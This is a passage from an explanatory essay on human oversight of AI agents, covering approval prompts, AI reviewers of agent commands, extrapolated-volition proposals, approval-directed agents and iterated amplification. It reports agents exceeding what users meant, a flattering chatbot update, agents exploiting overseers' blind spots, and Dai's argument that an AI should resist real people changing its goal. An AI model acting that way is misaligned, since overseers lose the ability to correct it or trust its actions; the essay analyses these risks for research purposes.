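These duties do not apply yet. Recent amendments moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a stand-alone system already on the market before its start date is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. An ordinary coding agent is outside the fields named here, but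 one that screened job applicants would fall under employment.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. Context mattered for the code reviewers, because a warning about automation bias would not have given them more hours or fewer pull requests.

DLA Piper also recommends recording every override and using patterns of disagreement to improve the system. That would help the system learn from the overseer's better judgments, but only if she makes them, since an overseer who approves actions without reading them leaves no disagreement to record.

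### Approving the plan

Short of slowing AI development, developers can ask overseers for fewer and better judgments, for example by asking them to approve a plan for the whole job before it starts. Answering fifty prompts at six seconds each takes five minutes, which is long enough to read a one-page plan properly. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans probably raised concerns about taste or scope rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

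The person still judges whether the job is worth doing and whether the approach is acceptable. An overseer who would approve the four-hundredth request to penalise a sub-agent without reading it might well pause over a plan to train thousands of them through negative feedback.

An overseer who approves a plan does not judge whether each step stays within it. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on his own machine. He could have approved a plan to "delete old branches" without noticing the ambiguity.

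### Asking only about rare actions

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agents need approval for only some actions. They can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need confirmation to submit a computing job or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agents' own permissions.

Such a rule can save much of the overseer's attention. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would ask for approval about eight times. The overseer could spend two minutes on each request and finish in 16 minutes, whereas spending ten seconds on every action would take nearly three hours.

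The overseer still decides on each exceptional action, and somebody has to decide which actions are exceptional. Anthropic had Claude classify actions one at a time, which cannot show whether many reversible steps add up to something irreversible. The classification may also depend on the moral question at issue. For example, deleting the sub-agents restores the computer to its earlier state, but if negative feedback made them suffer, deleting them does not undo the suffering.

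Showing people fewer approval prompts won't by itself make them attentive, because the testers who had seen few prompts still missed most of the dangerous commands. Each request also has to include an explanation of what the action would do and why it is unusual.

### Delegating routine review

Anthropic's auto mode uses a second AI model to approve or block an agent's actions. In August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only six that it missed, so having both check every command would have raised the total to 943.

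It did less well on real cases. In an earlier test, it let through 17 per cent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but made the error described above, treating the user's approval of, for example, a similar earlier action as consent to the new one.

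People still write the policy, which defines what the agent may touch, what the reviewer must always block, and which exceptions apply. They also take over when the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises them to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Writing a policy is slow, and its author can discuss it with colleagues and revise it, so the task suits considered judgment better than answering a stream of prompts. But if the policy allows negative feedback for sub-agents because its author never considered the question, no prompt will bring it to her attention.

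## Defining values by what people would want after reflection

The oldest proposal for dealing with judgments people have not yet formed is to give the AI system the goal of doing what people would want if they had considered the matter properly. This goal would cover even questions that whoever wrote a policy had overlooked.

People sometimes act on what someone else would want if they knew more. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew there was no orange juice. Your friend can tell you a minute later whether you guessed right, but nobody can check a guess about what people would think after a century of moral argument.

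The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. The reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people who choose a permanent goal for a powerful system will probably get some moral questions wrong, as every earlier generation did, and that the system may be better placed to find the mistakes. He also considered telling the system to do whatever is morally right, but that works only if there are moral facts to discover, while a goal defined by what people would want on reflection makes sense even if there are none.

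### Yudkowsky's definition, phrase by phrase

The best-known version of this idea is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish for under several conditions, including that they "knew more" and "thought faster". Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who might prefer a much simpler method after another week's thought. Yudkowsky also counts thinking smarter under "thought faster", so his proposal is meant to make up for a lack of capacity as well as a lack of time.

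The third condition is that people "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. In fact, he simply hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky excludes the killing from Fred's volition.

The fourth is that they "had grown up farther together". People form their views through contact with others, so a person who reflected alone would turn out differently. The system therefore has to model how people would influence one another.

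Two further phrases deal with disagreement. The system should act where people's extrapolated wishes converge, and keep options open where the outcome depends on decisions humanity has not yet made. It should also look for wishes that cohere, rather than just count votes. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

The last two phrases apply the procedure to itself. Before the system counts one of Fred's desires, it must work out whether he would want that desire counted. It must also work out whether people would want a different procedure altogether, and if so, replace itself or shut down. Yudkowsky intends this to protect against mistakes by the programmers. Their first version doesn't have to be exactly right, as long as it is good enough to find out what should replace it.

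Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate the values of everyone now alive, because he thought the programmers deserved no more say than anybody else. This also gives rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the system.

### Acting before the answer arrives

Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to allow a million sub-agents trained with negative feedback. To find her extrapolated volition, the system would need a model of her mind good enough to predict what she would want after studying the research on animal pain and artificial learners, arguing with people who disagree, and undergoing any changes in the kind of person she wants to be. It would need an equally good model of everyone else. Evans and colleagues found it hard to predict even what people would think after a few more minutes.

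Yudkowsky used three rough measures for such difficulties. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that the overseer would end up objecting to negative feedback. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she refuses to consider that software could suffer but would be indignant to learn that she had been hurting it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain her eventual conclusion to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

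All three should weaken the case for action more than the case for restraint. Yudkowsky imagined an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. By the time he published the essay, he doubted that rules of this kind belonged in the first version, because always requiring broad agreement could make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace.

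Yudkowsky wanted an early system to leave the question open when the spread and muddle are too great, and to call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

Some invented numbers show why waiting can be right even if "yes" is the likelier answer. Suppose the system thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that reflection would permit the sub-agents. Creating them is worth 10 units if so and −40 if not. If the system creates them now, the expected value is

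0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5.

If it can find out first, at a cost of 1 unit in delay, it will create them only if the answer is yes, and the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

With these stakes, it should go ahead without finding out only if it is more than 97.5 per cent sure.

A system that treats its best guess about people's values as settled will never do this calculation, because it assigns no value to learning more. To do the calculation, it has to treat that guess as an estimate of something outside itself, which is what these particular people would want. The calculation also assumes that the answer is available for 1 unit. If finding the answer takes forty years of philosophy, the system will have to make many decisions about sub-agents before it has one.

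### A number nobody has to calculate

Phrases like "grown up farther together" are too vague to program. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to replace them with mathematics. As far as he knew, his was the first precise statement of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

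*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay, describes the construction's two main parts as a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment for it to think in.

The model starts from a detailed record of a real person's brain. Many programs could reproduce it, so the definition needs a rule for choosing among them. A standard rule gives each program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ and discards every program that conflicts with the record. Short programs then get the most weight, and with enough data they should behave as the person would in situations outside the record.

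The environment is also a program. It might give the person a comfortable room, a notebook, other people to talk to and a computer of unlimited power. Call the brain model *B* and the environment *E*. At each step *t*, the brain is in state *bₜ*, receives the input *xₜ* and produces the output *yₜ*, while the environment is in state *eₜ*:

(*bₜ₊₁*, *yₜ*) = *B*(*bₜ*, *xₜ*)

(*eₜ₊₁*, *xₜ₊₁*) = *E*(*eₜ*, *yₜ*)

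*U* is the number that the person has left in a designated place after a fixed number of steps, *T*, and the AI's goal is to make *U* as large as possible. If each step represents a millisecond, two centuries of thought take about 6.3 trillion steps. Extending the time from two minutes to two centuries changes only *T* and doesn't make the definition longer, so the definition can allow the person more time to think than any real overseer has.

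*U* has a definite value even if nobody runs the program, just as the trillion-trillionth digit of π does even though nobody has calculated it. The AI can reason about what the person would probably conclude and improve its estimate as it learns more.

The AI can affect *U*, even though a formula fixes its value, because the person in the simulation can define *U* as a score for how well the real world goes. Calculating that score includes working out what the AI does. If the person concludes after a century that negative feedback harms sub-agents, a world full of suffering sub-agents will score badly, and the AI has a reason not to create one.

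Readers of the proposal soon noticed that the AI might also raise *U* by influencing the simulated person to choose a standard that is easy to satisfy. The suggested remedy was to let nothing from the AI into the simulation. This is difficult because the simulated person, who has unlimited computing power, might simulate the AI out of curiosity. Another reader asked how intelligent the person has to be. A very unintelligent person would presumably fail, and it is hard to show that a person of ordinary intelligence would succeed.

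*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano assumes consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its results. A person who reflected for a century might decide that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and would then have to express that as a score. The essay suggests that Christiano probably chose consequentialism more because it suits optimising machines than for ethical reasons, although the essay's author also favours it.

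The essay also objects that handing the question to a hypothetical person only postpones answering it. For an overseer who lacks time, though, the purpose is to move the question to a setting with more time, which helps only if someone can retrieve the answer. *Counterfactual do-what-I-mean* separates writing down an expression for what people mean from building an AI that can estimate the expression's value with limited computing power, and describes both as hard. Christiano's construction does only the first. In a later discussion, Christiano accepted that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about so abstract a definition.

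*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a more modest design, in which a program predicts how a real person would answer each question and asks her at random 1 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 questions she would answer about 100, and developers could compare those answers with the predictions. They could not check predictions about the version of her that has thought for 200 years, because nobody can consult that version.

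### Overseers with safety problems of their own

In 2018, Wei Dai argued that many AI safety problems have counterparts in people. Developers worry that a model will behave badly when it receives inputs that are unlike its training data or designed to mislead it. People's habits and instincts also developed in a narrow range of situations. They may make poor choices when they suddenly acquire great power or a strange new technology, or when a skilled manipulator targets them. Dai therefore thought developers should not start by assuming that the human overseer is safe.

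An idealised human could be safer. Dai's example is a detailed computer emulation of someone's brain that lives with others in a familiar, supportive virtual world. Nobody outside can manipulate these people, and they encounter new ideas only when they feel ready. The AI's ultimate goal would refer to their reflective equilibrium, the state in which their principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together and further thought no longer changes either.

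An early AI could not compute what the idealised people would want. Dai therefore proposed a hybrid, in which developers tell the AI that it can serve its ultimate goal, for now, by imitating actual people or inferring their values from what they do and say. If these people become corrupted, the AI may by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out what to do directly from the idealised people's values.

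Suppose the overseer approves the sub-agents after a persuasive campaign by the company that sells them. A system trained with RLHF would learn from her approval as it would from any other. Under Dai's proposal, her approval is evidence of what her idealised counterpart would say, but weak evidence if the campaign would have persuaded her whether or not its claims were true. Approvals she gives in haste, without reading, are weak evidence for the same reason.

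The drawback is that the system may resist correction. Dai wrote that it should resist any attempt by real people to change its ultimate goal, and that it should start protecting itself from them before it detects any corruption, because those people could all go wrong in the same direction without contradicting each other.

That is dangerous if the system has misunderstood its goal. An overseer who objects because someone has manipulated her may use the same words as one who has spotted a mistake. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the overseer is corrupted, in which case she always objects. If she is sound, she objects 90 per cent of the time when the system has misunderstood its goal, and 2 per cent of the time when it hasn't. A system that starts with a 5 per cent probability that it has misunderstood should raise this to about 29 per cent when she objects, which is surely enough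 to make it stop. A system that starts at 0.1 per cent should raise it only to about 0.8 per cent, and may carry on. The overseer's power to correct the system therefore depends on the probability it starts with, and a system with a badly mistaken goal may also have that probability wrong.

Another researcher in the same discussion preferred training the people who supervise AI systems until they no longer had such problems. Dai asked whether any training could reliably prevent corruption in people with that much power.

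### Gut reactions as a check

A participant in that discussion thought Dai had the danger backwards, and that instinct protects people from the errors they make when they reflect. Someone can reason his way to a grand theory that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, while his gut tells him that killing so many people is wrong.

The history of political violence partly supports this objection, but Dai replied that instincts are reliable only in situations like those that shaped them. He imagined someone playing a computer game who finds that it has accidentally evolved a species that seems sentient. Instinct is a poor guide to whether the player may switch the game off. Always choosing the option that looks cautious doesn't work either, because keeping the game running forever could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. An overseer who learns that a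 million sub-agents are already running faces much the same choice. Dai later suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other.

One way to check a prediction of what people would want after reflection is to let somebody react to the outcome before it takes effect. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was unsure whether this was wise. An American from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone and disgusted by interracial marriage. Even a very good future would contain something to horrify people today, so the judge couldn't tell from horror alone whether values had improved or decayed. The Last Judge would also be an overseer answering an unfamiliar question in limited time, which is the problem that defining values by reflection was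 supposed to solve.

Yudkowsky thought friends should defer to a person's present judgment. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", his friends should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering for others' good. Yudkowsky thought different precautions applied to an AI, but someone who doubts that an AI would extrapolate much better than a friend has reason to apply the same rule to it.

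### What sheltered people would not know

A person who reflects in a safe virtual room may lack experience that matters to the judgment. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people. He must have known that it was very unpleasant, but he quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself. One of Dai's critics used this case to argue that the real people in a situation may judge it better than idealised people who think about it from far away.

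The reply was that idealised people can choose their experiences. If they think they need to undergo waterboarding before judging it, they can, once they have worked out how to do so safely. The critic accepted this and withdrew the objection. Unlike in real life, nobody forces an experience on idealised people before they are ready.

The reply shows that they could have the experience, but not that they would. Someone comfortable may decide that a description is enough, as Hitchens apparently did at first. Being in the room may also change their motives. Participants in the discussion pointed out that an idealised person might favour the emulation's interests over the original's, or conclude that she is living in a simulation and behave differently as a result.

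Even being able to choose any experience may not be enough in the case of the sub-agents, because no human can find out what it is like to be a program that receives negative feedback, if it is like anything at all.

### The same arguments in a different order

Both proposals work best if different routes of reflection lead to the same view, but they may not. Suppose an overseer's view of the sub-agents is a number from 0 (forbid them) to 10 (allow them freely), and she starts at 5. She takes an argument seriously only if its conclusion is within 3 points of her current view, in which case she moves halfway towards it. An argument about suffering supports a view of 2, and another about the benefits of the sub-agents supports a view of 8.

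If she hears the argument about suffering first, she moves to 3.5. The other argument is now 4.5 points away, so she dismisses it. If she hears the argument about benefits first, she moves to 6.5 and dismisses the one about suffering. Only the order of the arguments differs, and she can take as much time as she likes. More time widens the gap, because each time she returns to the argument she accepted, she moves further from the one she rejected.

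People's starting points differ widely. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain abstract pattern eventually dies out. Giving the hunter more facts would not obviously give him the scientist's curiosity. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* adds that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on what earns them status. People in groups that reward them for never changing their minds may want to keep their views from changing through further reflection. If the system follows that wish, it will not extrapolate their views very far, but if it overrides the wish, it is no longer extrapolating them as those people want.

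In an essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a person can be idealised in many ways and that there may be no single correct one. Asking the idealised people to choose the method doesn't help, because someone has to choose which idealised people to ask. A vastly more intelligent version of a person might also have values that the person finds alien, and it is not obvious why the person should obey it. Carlsmith still thinks it is useful to imagine such people as advisers whose conclusions a person can weigh and then accept or reject.

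Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this and was not very worried about it. He thought different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and that any of them would do as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. The coherence requirement also limits the damage, because the system acts only where the end points agree. If they all include a ban on torturing sub-agents for fun, the system can rely on that. They may disagree about ordinary negative feedback, in which case a system that follows his rule will leave the matter open. The proposal's usefulness therefore depends on how many questions the end points agree on, which is unknown.

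### From a definition to a trained system

Even a perfect definition has no effect on a system that pursues some other goal. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* shares the aim of handing humanity's future to a healthy process of moral growth, but says the frontier of alignment research is whether anyone can point an advanced AI at anything at all. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends extrapolated volition as a goal only to people who are extremely confident they can align a system with complicated targets.

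Under current training methods, developers cannot reward a system for matching the idealised overseer, because her judgments are hypothetical. They have only the real overseer's labels. Suppose she labels 10,000 answers in a hurry, and 200 of those labels differ from the verdicts she would reach after reflection. A system that predicts her hurried verdicts will match every label, while one that always gives her considered verdicts will match 98 per cent, and training will treat the other 2 per cent as errors to correct.

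Developers could write the definition into the system's instructions, but training on the labels would still push the system towards the hurried verdicts in those 200 cases. Dai's hybrid has the same weakness, because it requires a system that already treats the labels as evidence about something else, and his proposal doesn't include a way to train one. Developers could correct the 200 labels if they could identify them, but that would require the considered judgments that nobody has had time to make.

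## Approval-directed agents and iterated amplification

Christiano, who had tried to define a goal through a simulated person, also proposed a design that needs only the judgment an overseer reaches after an afternoon of thought. Developers can obtain that judgment, but not the one she would reach after two centuries. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes an agent that estimates the rating *R*(*a*) its overseer would give each available action *a* if she considered it at length. The agent takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[*R*(*a*)].

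If developers had a system that could assign a probability to any English sentence, they could use it to estimate how highly the overseer would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, after she had understood the situation and thought about it at length, perhaps for a few hours. They would repeat this for every available action.

The overseer seldom rates anything herself. Because her hours of thought are hypothetical, an agent that makes a billion small choices a second could in principle treat each one as if she had spent an afternoon considering it. The design is related to indirect normativity, but the overseer judges actions instead of whole futures, and Christiano thinks this makes her task far easier. To judge a future that spans billions of years, she might first have to work out what kind of society she wants and become a much wiser person. To rate an action well enough to guide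 the agent, she needs to know only what the agent knows. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, for example, she only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence.

### The weaker of agent and overseer

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it thinks the action is good and expects the overseer to think so too. The weaker of their two judgments therefore limits the quality of its decisions. For example, a chess program that plays the moves its overseer thinks are good will lose to one that plays moves that are actually good.

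Christiano hopes to raise the limit by strengthening the hypothetical overseer, who can have assistants, powerful computers, hindsight and a lot of time. She can also judge smaller steps. If she rates each of the chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, the program may play much better chess than she does.

On moral questions, the agent is limited to what the overseer would think after those few hours. Even if it has read everything about animal pain, it can't improve on her verdict about the sub-agents, and she may well be undecided. How she turns her doubt into a rating then matters a great deal. In Christiano's example, the agent is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If she always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected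 rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. Christiano suggests that she instead rate actions by what was sensible given the agent's knowledge, or punish a wrong crossing heavily and excessive caution only slightly.

The sub-agents present the same problem. In the earlier example, there was a 70 per cent chance that creating them would be permitted on reflection, and creating them was worth 10 units if so and −40 if not. If the overseer rates the better option 1 and the worse one 0, the expected rating is 0.7 for creating them and 0.3 for holding back. If her ratings instead reflect the stakes on the same scale, permitted creation gets 1, forbidden creation gets 0 and holding back gets 0.8. Creating them still has an expected rating of 0.7, which is now lower than the rating for holding back. A busy overseer who only marks the better option will therefore get an agent that recklessly creates the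 sub-agents.

### Careless ratings and a wide search

Christiano expects approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". He argues that if the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent will be half-hearted, but she will soon notice the mistake unless she has approved actions that conceal it. But a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from her, because she would correct it.

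The April 2025 ChatGPT update partly fits this expectation, because OpenAI's staff noticed the model's flattery within days. But by then the model had also urged people to act on impulse, so a system can do harm without being hostile. Similarly, an agent that creates a million sub-agents because a tired overseer would have approved them isn't working against her, but she can't undo any suffering they experience.

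The argument gets weaker as the agent considers more options. Suppose the best honest plan would get a rating of 0.9, while one possible plan in a million is terrible but would get a 1 because of a blind spot in the overseer's judgment. An agent that compares 100 plans has a 0.01 per cent chance of finding such a plan. An agent that compares ten million is almost certain to find one, and will choose it because it has the highest rating. If haste makes blind spots a hundred times more common, comparing 100,000 plans is enough to make finding one almost certain.

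A reader of the proposal described an extreme version in which a simulated overseer sits in a box and turns a dial to rate a description of every possible action. The search would eventually find a description that brainwashes her into approving. A second reader replied that this is a danger mainly when the agent searches over long sequences of actions, and that the overseer should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the options. But the second reader accepted that even a stupid process will find actions she misjudges if it searches far enough.

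Christiano's remedy is to apply approval to the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The agent would carry out a step of reasoning only if the overseer would rate that step highly, and she would be unlikely to approve of a search for plans that fool her. One critic replied that this only moves her errors from judging actions to judging steps of reasoning.

Even an agent that never looks for its overseer's blind spots may end up exploiting them. Training keeps whatever earns high ratings, so a line of thought about an unrelated topic may survive because it happens to trigger a flaw in her judgment. If she inspects the agent's reasoning for signs of an attack, she will find none. One proposed defence is to examine successive versions of the agent during training and retrain from just before the problem began, but this works only if at least one of those versions looks suspicious.

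She may also lack information that the agent has. A painting can look original to someone who doesn't know which pictures the agent copied. Arbital's *Informed oversight* treats this as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because the agent has an incentive to do its best only if her ratings account for the information it has.

Christiano's claim is therefore most convincing for agents that consider few options and take actions people can reverse. It is much less reassuring about powerful optimisers, which later systems may well be.

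### Leaving decisions open

A system with the wrong goal may never correct it. Christiano also worries about other early choices, such as a bad theory of decision-making or a bad attitude towards infinite quantities, which developers might build in without noticing. An approval-directed agent doesn't need settled answers to these questions. When an unforeseen situation arises, it does what the overseer would approve of at that point. It can also change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if she would approve of the change.

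The freedom to replace the overseer is also a weakness. One reader pointed out that a manipulator only has to persuade the overseer once, to hand over her role, rather than influence every decision. The reader suggested requiring an outside observer to approve the handover, but conceded that the manipulator might deceive the observer too.

### Getting usable ratings from an unreliable person

To train such an agent, developers need some real ratings, and Christiano has suggested several ways to collect them from people whose judgments are noisy and inconsistent. One is to ask for comparisons. In his example, an overseer wants to know whether a cup of coffee would improve Alice's life. The overseer could estimate how happy Alice would be in a year with and without the coffee, then subtract, but the errors in the two estimates would be much larger than the effect of the coffee.

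Suppose two actions differ in quality by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and each score the overseer gives has a standard error of 10. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 14, so she would have to score both actions 200 times and average the differences to reduce the error to 1. If she can compare the actions directly with an error of 2, averaging four comparisons gives the same precision. Christiano hopes that the error in a comparison depends on how much the actions differ, not on how good or bad they both are.

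Comparisons can also handle some inconsistency in the overseer's judgments. Suppose two copies of the agent each propose an action, and each copy's reward is the amount by which the overseer prefers its proposal to the other's, which is negative if she prefers the other's. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same amount, no set of scores fits her answers. The game still has an equilibrium, in which each copy proposes A, B and C each a third of the time. Neither copy will propose an action D that she thinks worse than all three. Christiano concludes that the agent at least avoids anything unambiguously worse than another option it could think of.

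The game doesn't remove a shared bias, though. If the pharmacist always prefers the shorter answer, both copies will learn to write short ones.

The agent may also be unsure what the overseer would value after reflection, and then it needs a common unit for weighing the possibilities. Christiano recommends a unit whose value changes less than that of money, such as a minute of her time plus 0.1 per cent of a day's income. If the agent instead measured a decision by how many dollars she would accept in exchange, an unlikely possibility could dominate the estimate. For example, a decision normally worth $10 to her might be worth $1 million if she came to regard money as almost worthless. A 1 per cent chance of that would raise the decision's expected value to about $10,010.

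Christiano also suggests concentrating training on high-stakes decisions. If one request in 1,000 matters far more than the rest, developers can show the agent such requests 100 times as often and divide the rewards for them by 100. Their contribution to the total reward stays the same, but they now make up about 900 of every 10,000 training cases instead of 10. This also helps an overseer with little time, because she spends more of it on the requests that matter most. Developers can't oversample a catastrophe that has never happened, so he would use simulations for such cases.

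### A cycle of helping and imitating

None of these methods improves the overseer's judgment. To do that, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The method builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the aim as powerful assistants that can compete with less safe systems and that only try to help their operators.

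Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes one version of iterated amplification. *M* is a fast model, and Amp(*M*) is the procedure in which a person answers a question with *M*'s help. Developers train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*)'s answers. The person then has a better assistant, so Amp(*M*) improves too, and the developers repeat the cycle.

Suppose the overseer has ten minutes for each question. Developers first train a model, *M*₀, to imitate the answers she gives on her own. In the next round, someone asks her whether the system may train a million sub-agents with negative feedback. She asks copies of *M*₀ five smaller questions, such as what the feedback changes inside a sub-agent, or whether rewards alone would work. She then reads the replies and answers the original question. The developers collect many such answers and train *M*₁ to give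 them directly. In the following round, she still has ten minutes, but she asks copies of *M*₁ for help instead.

If *Wₙ* is the number of ten-minute pieces of work that an answer from *Mₙ* represents, then

*Wₙ* = 1 + 5*Wₙ₋₁*, with *W*₀ = 1.

After six rounds, *W*₆ is 19,531. That is about 3,255 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, although the overseer never spent more than ten minutes on a question and the finished model may answer in seconds. She may not have to take part every time, since Hubinger notes that the model can stand in for her in a fixed share of cases, or whenever it is confident.

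The idealised limit of the process is HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same machine. She therefore consults a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano calls this the best way he currently knows to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thinks it has plenty of problems. According to Hubinger, training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time.

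HCH is a fixed point, a model *M* for which *M* = Amp(*M*). A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that there may be many fixed points, some of them strange. For example, if the overseer passes every question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any answer satisfies the equation. Starting from the overseer's unaided answers avoids this case, because the first model has nothing to pass the question to.

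An amplified overseer can also rate an agent's actions. "Considered at length" then means considered with the help of many assistants, a process developers can carry out and record.

### Whether short pieces add up to long thought

The proposal assumes that people can divide long deliberation into pieces short enough for someone with little time. One defender gave the example of buying a house. With enough time, she would visit dozens of neighbourhoods in each of hundreds of cities and check their safety, prices and shops. Many copies of her could do the same work at once, with some each checking one feature of one neighbourhood and others combining the reports.

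Another researcher saw no reason to expect HCH to resemble one person thinking for a long time. A defender replied that the resemblance doesn't have to be exact. The argument requires only that a large team of non-experts be as capable together as an expert. HCH is also more like one person than it seems, because someone who thinks about a problem for a hundred years also works on one part at a time. But she remembers working on the earlier parts, whereas the people in the tree know only what the others have written down for them.

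Researchers call this way of working factored cognition, and Ought set out to test it with people.

### Ninety seconds or ten minutes each

Ought (2018) reported seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one small part of the problem at a time and could answer it or split it further. In most sessions, each part had a 90-second limit.

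One person could answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes, but the groups needed at least one to two hours and finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and total time, and judged the method "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also found that the 90-second limit made people work frantically, which might make the problems harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much people read and wrote, for example to 400 characters each way.

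*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a similar experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns working on mathematical puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each had ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next person. They spent 48 hours in total on the 40 puzzles they started, but solved only four.

One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending his whole ten minutes reading it. He made more progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Forty-one people worked in turn on one puzzle, for nearly seven hours in total. A mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end, probably because nobody had enough time to understand the program and find it.

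Most of the volunteers had little practice, and some might not have solved the puzzles alone either, so Goldhaber and Evans drew no general conclusion about factored cognition. Still, handing work over takes time, because the next person must first understand the state of the problem. If that takes six minutes, a person with ten minutes has four left to solve it, while a person with an hour has 54.

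### Judging an argument without reading the text

In "Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time", Ought (2020) limited what people could read rather than how long they had. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then built an argument for it from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it.

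Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Some read 200 characters of quotation and 200 characters of rebuttal, then judged whether the quotation supported a smaller claim. Others assumed the smaller claims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
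|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| An argument in two layers | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The arguments helped, since judges who saw only the claim were guessing. The second layer made almost no difference, although the proposal depends on extra layers. Ought also chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row. With another reasonable rule, the accuracy of the two-layer arguments fell to 59 per cent.

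When every step must pass, longer arguments are more likely to be rejected, even if they are sound. The two-layer arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If judges accept each sound step 90 per cent of the time, independently, about 64 per cent of sound arguments of that length will pass. With 20 steps, only 12 per cent will. A lower standard for each step would let through more sound arguments, but also more bad ones.

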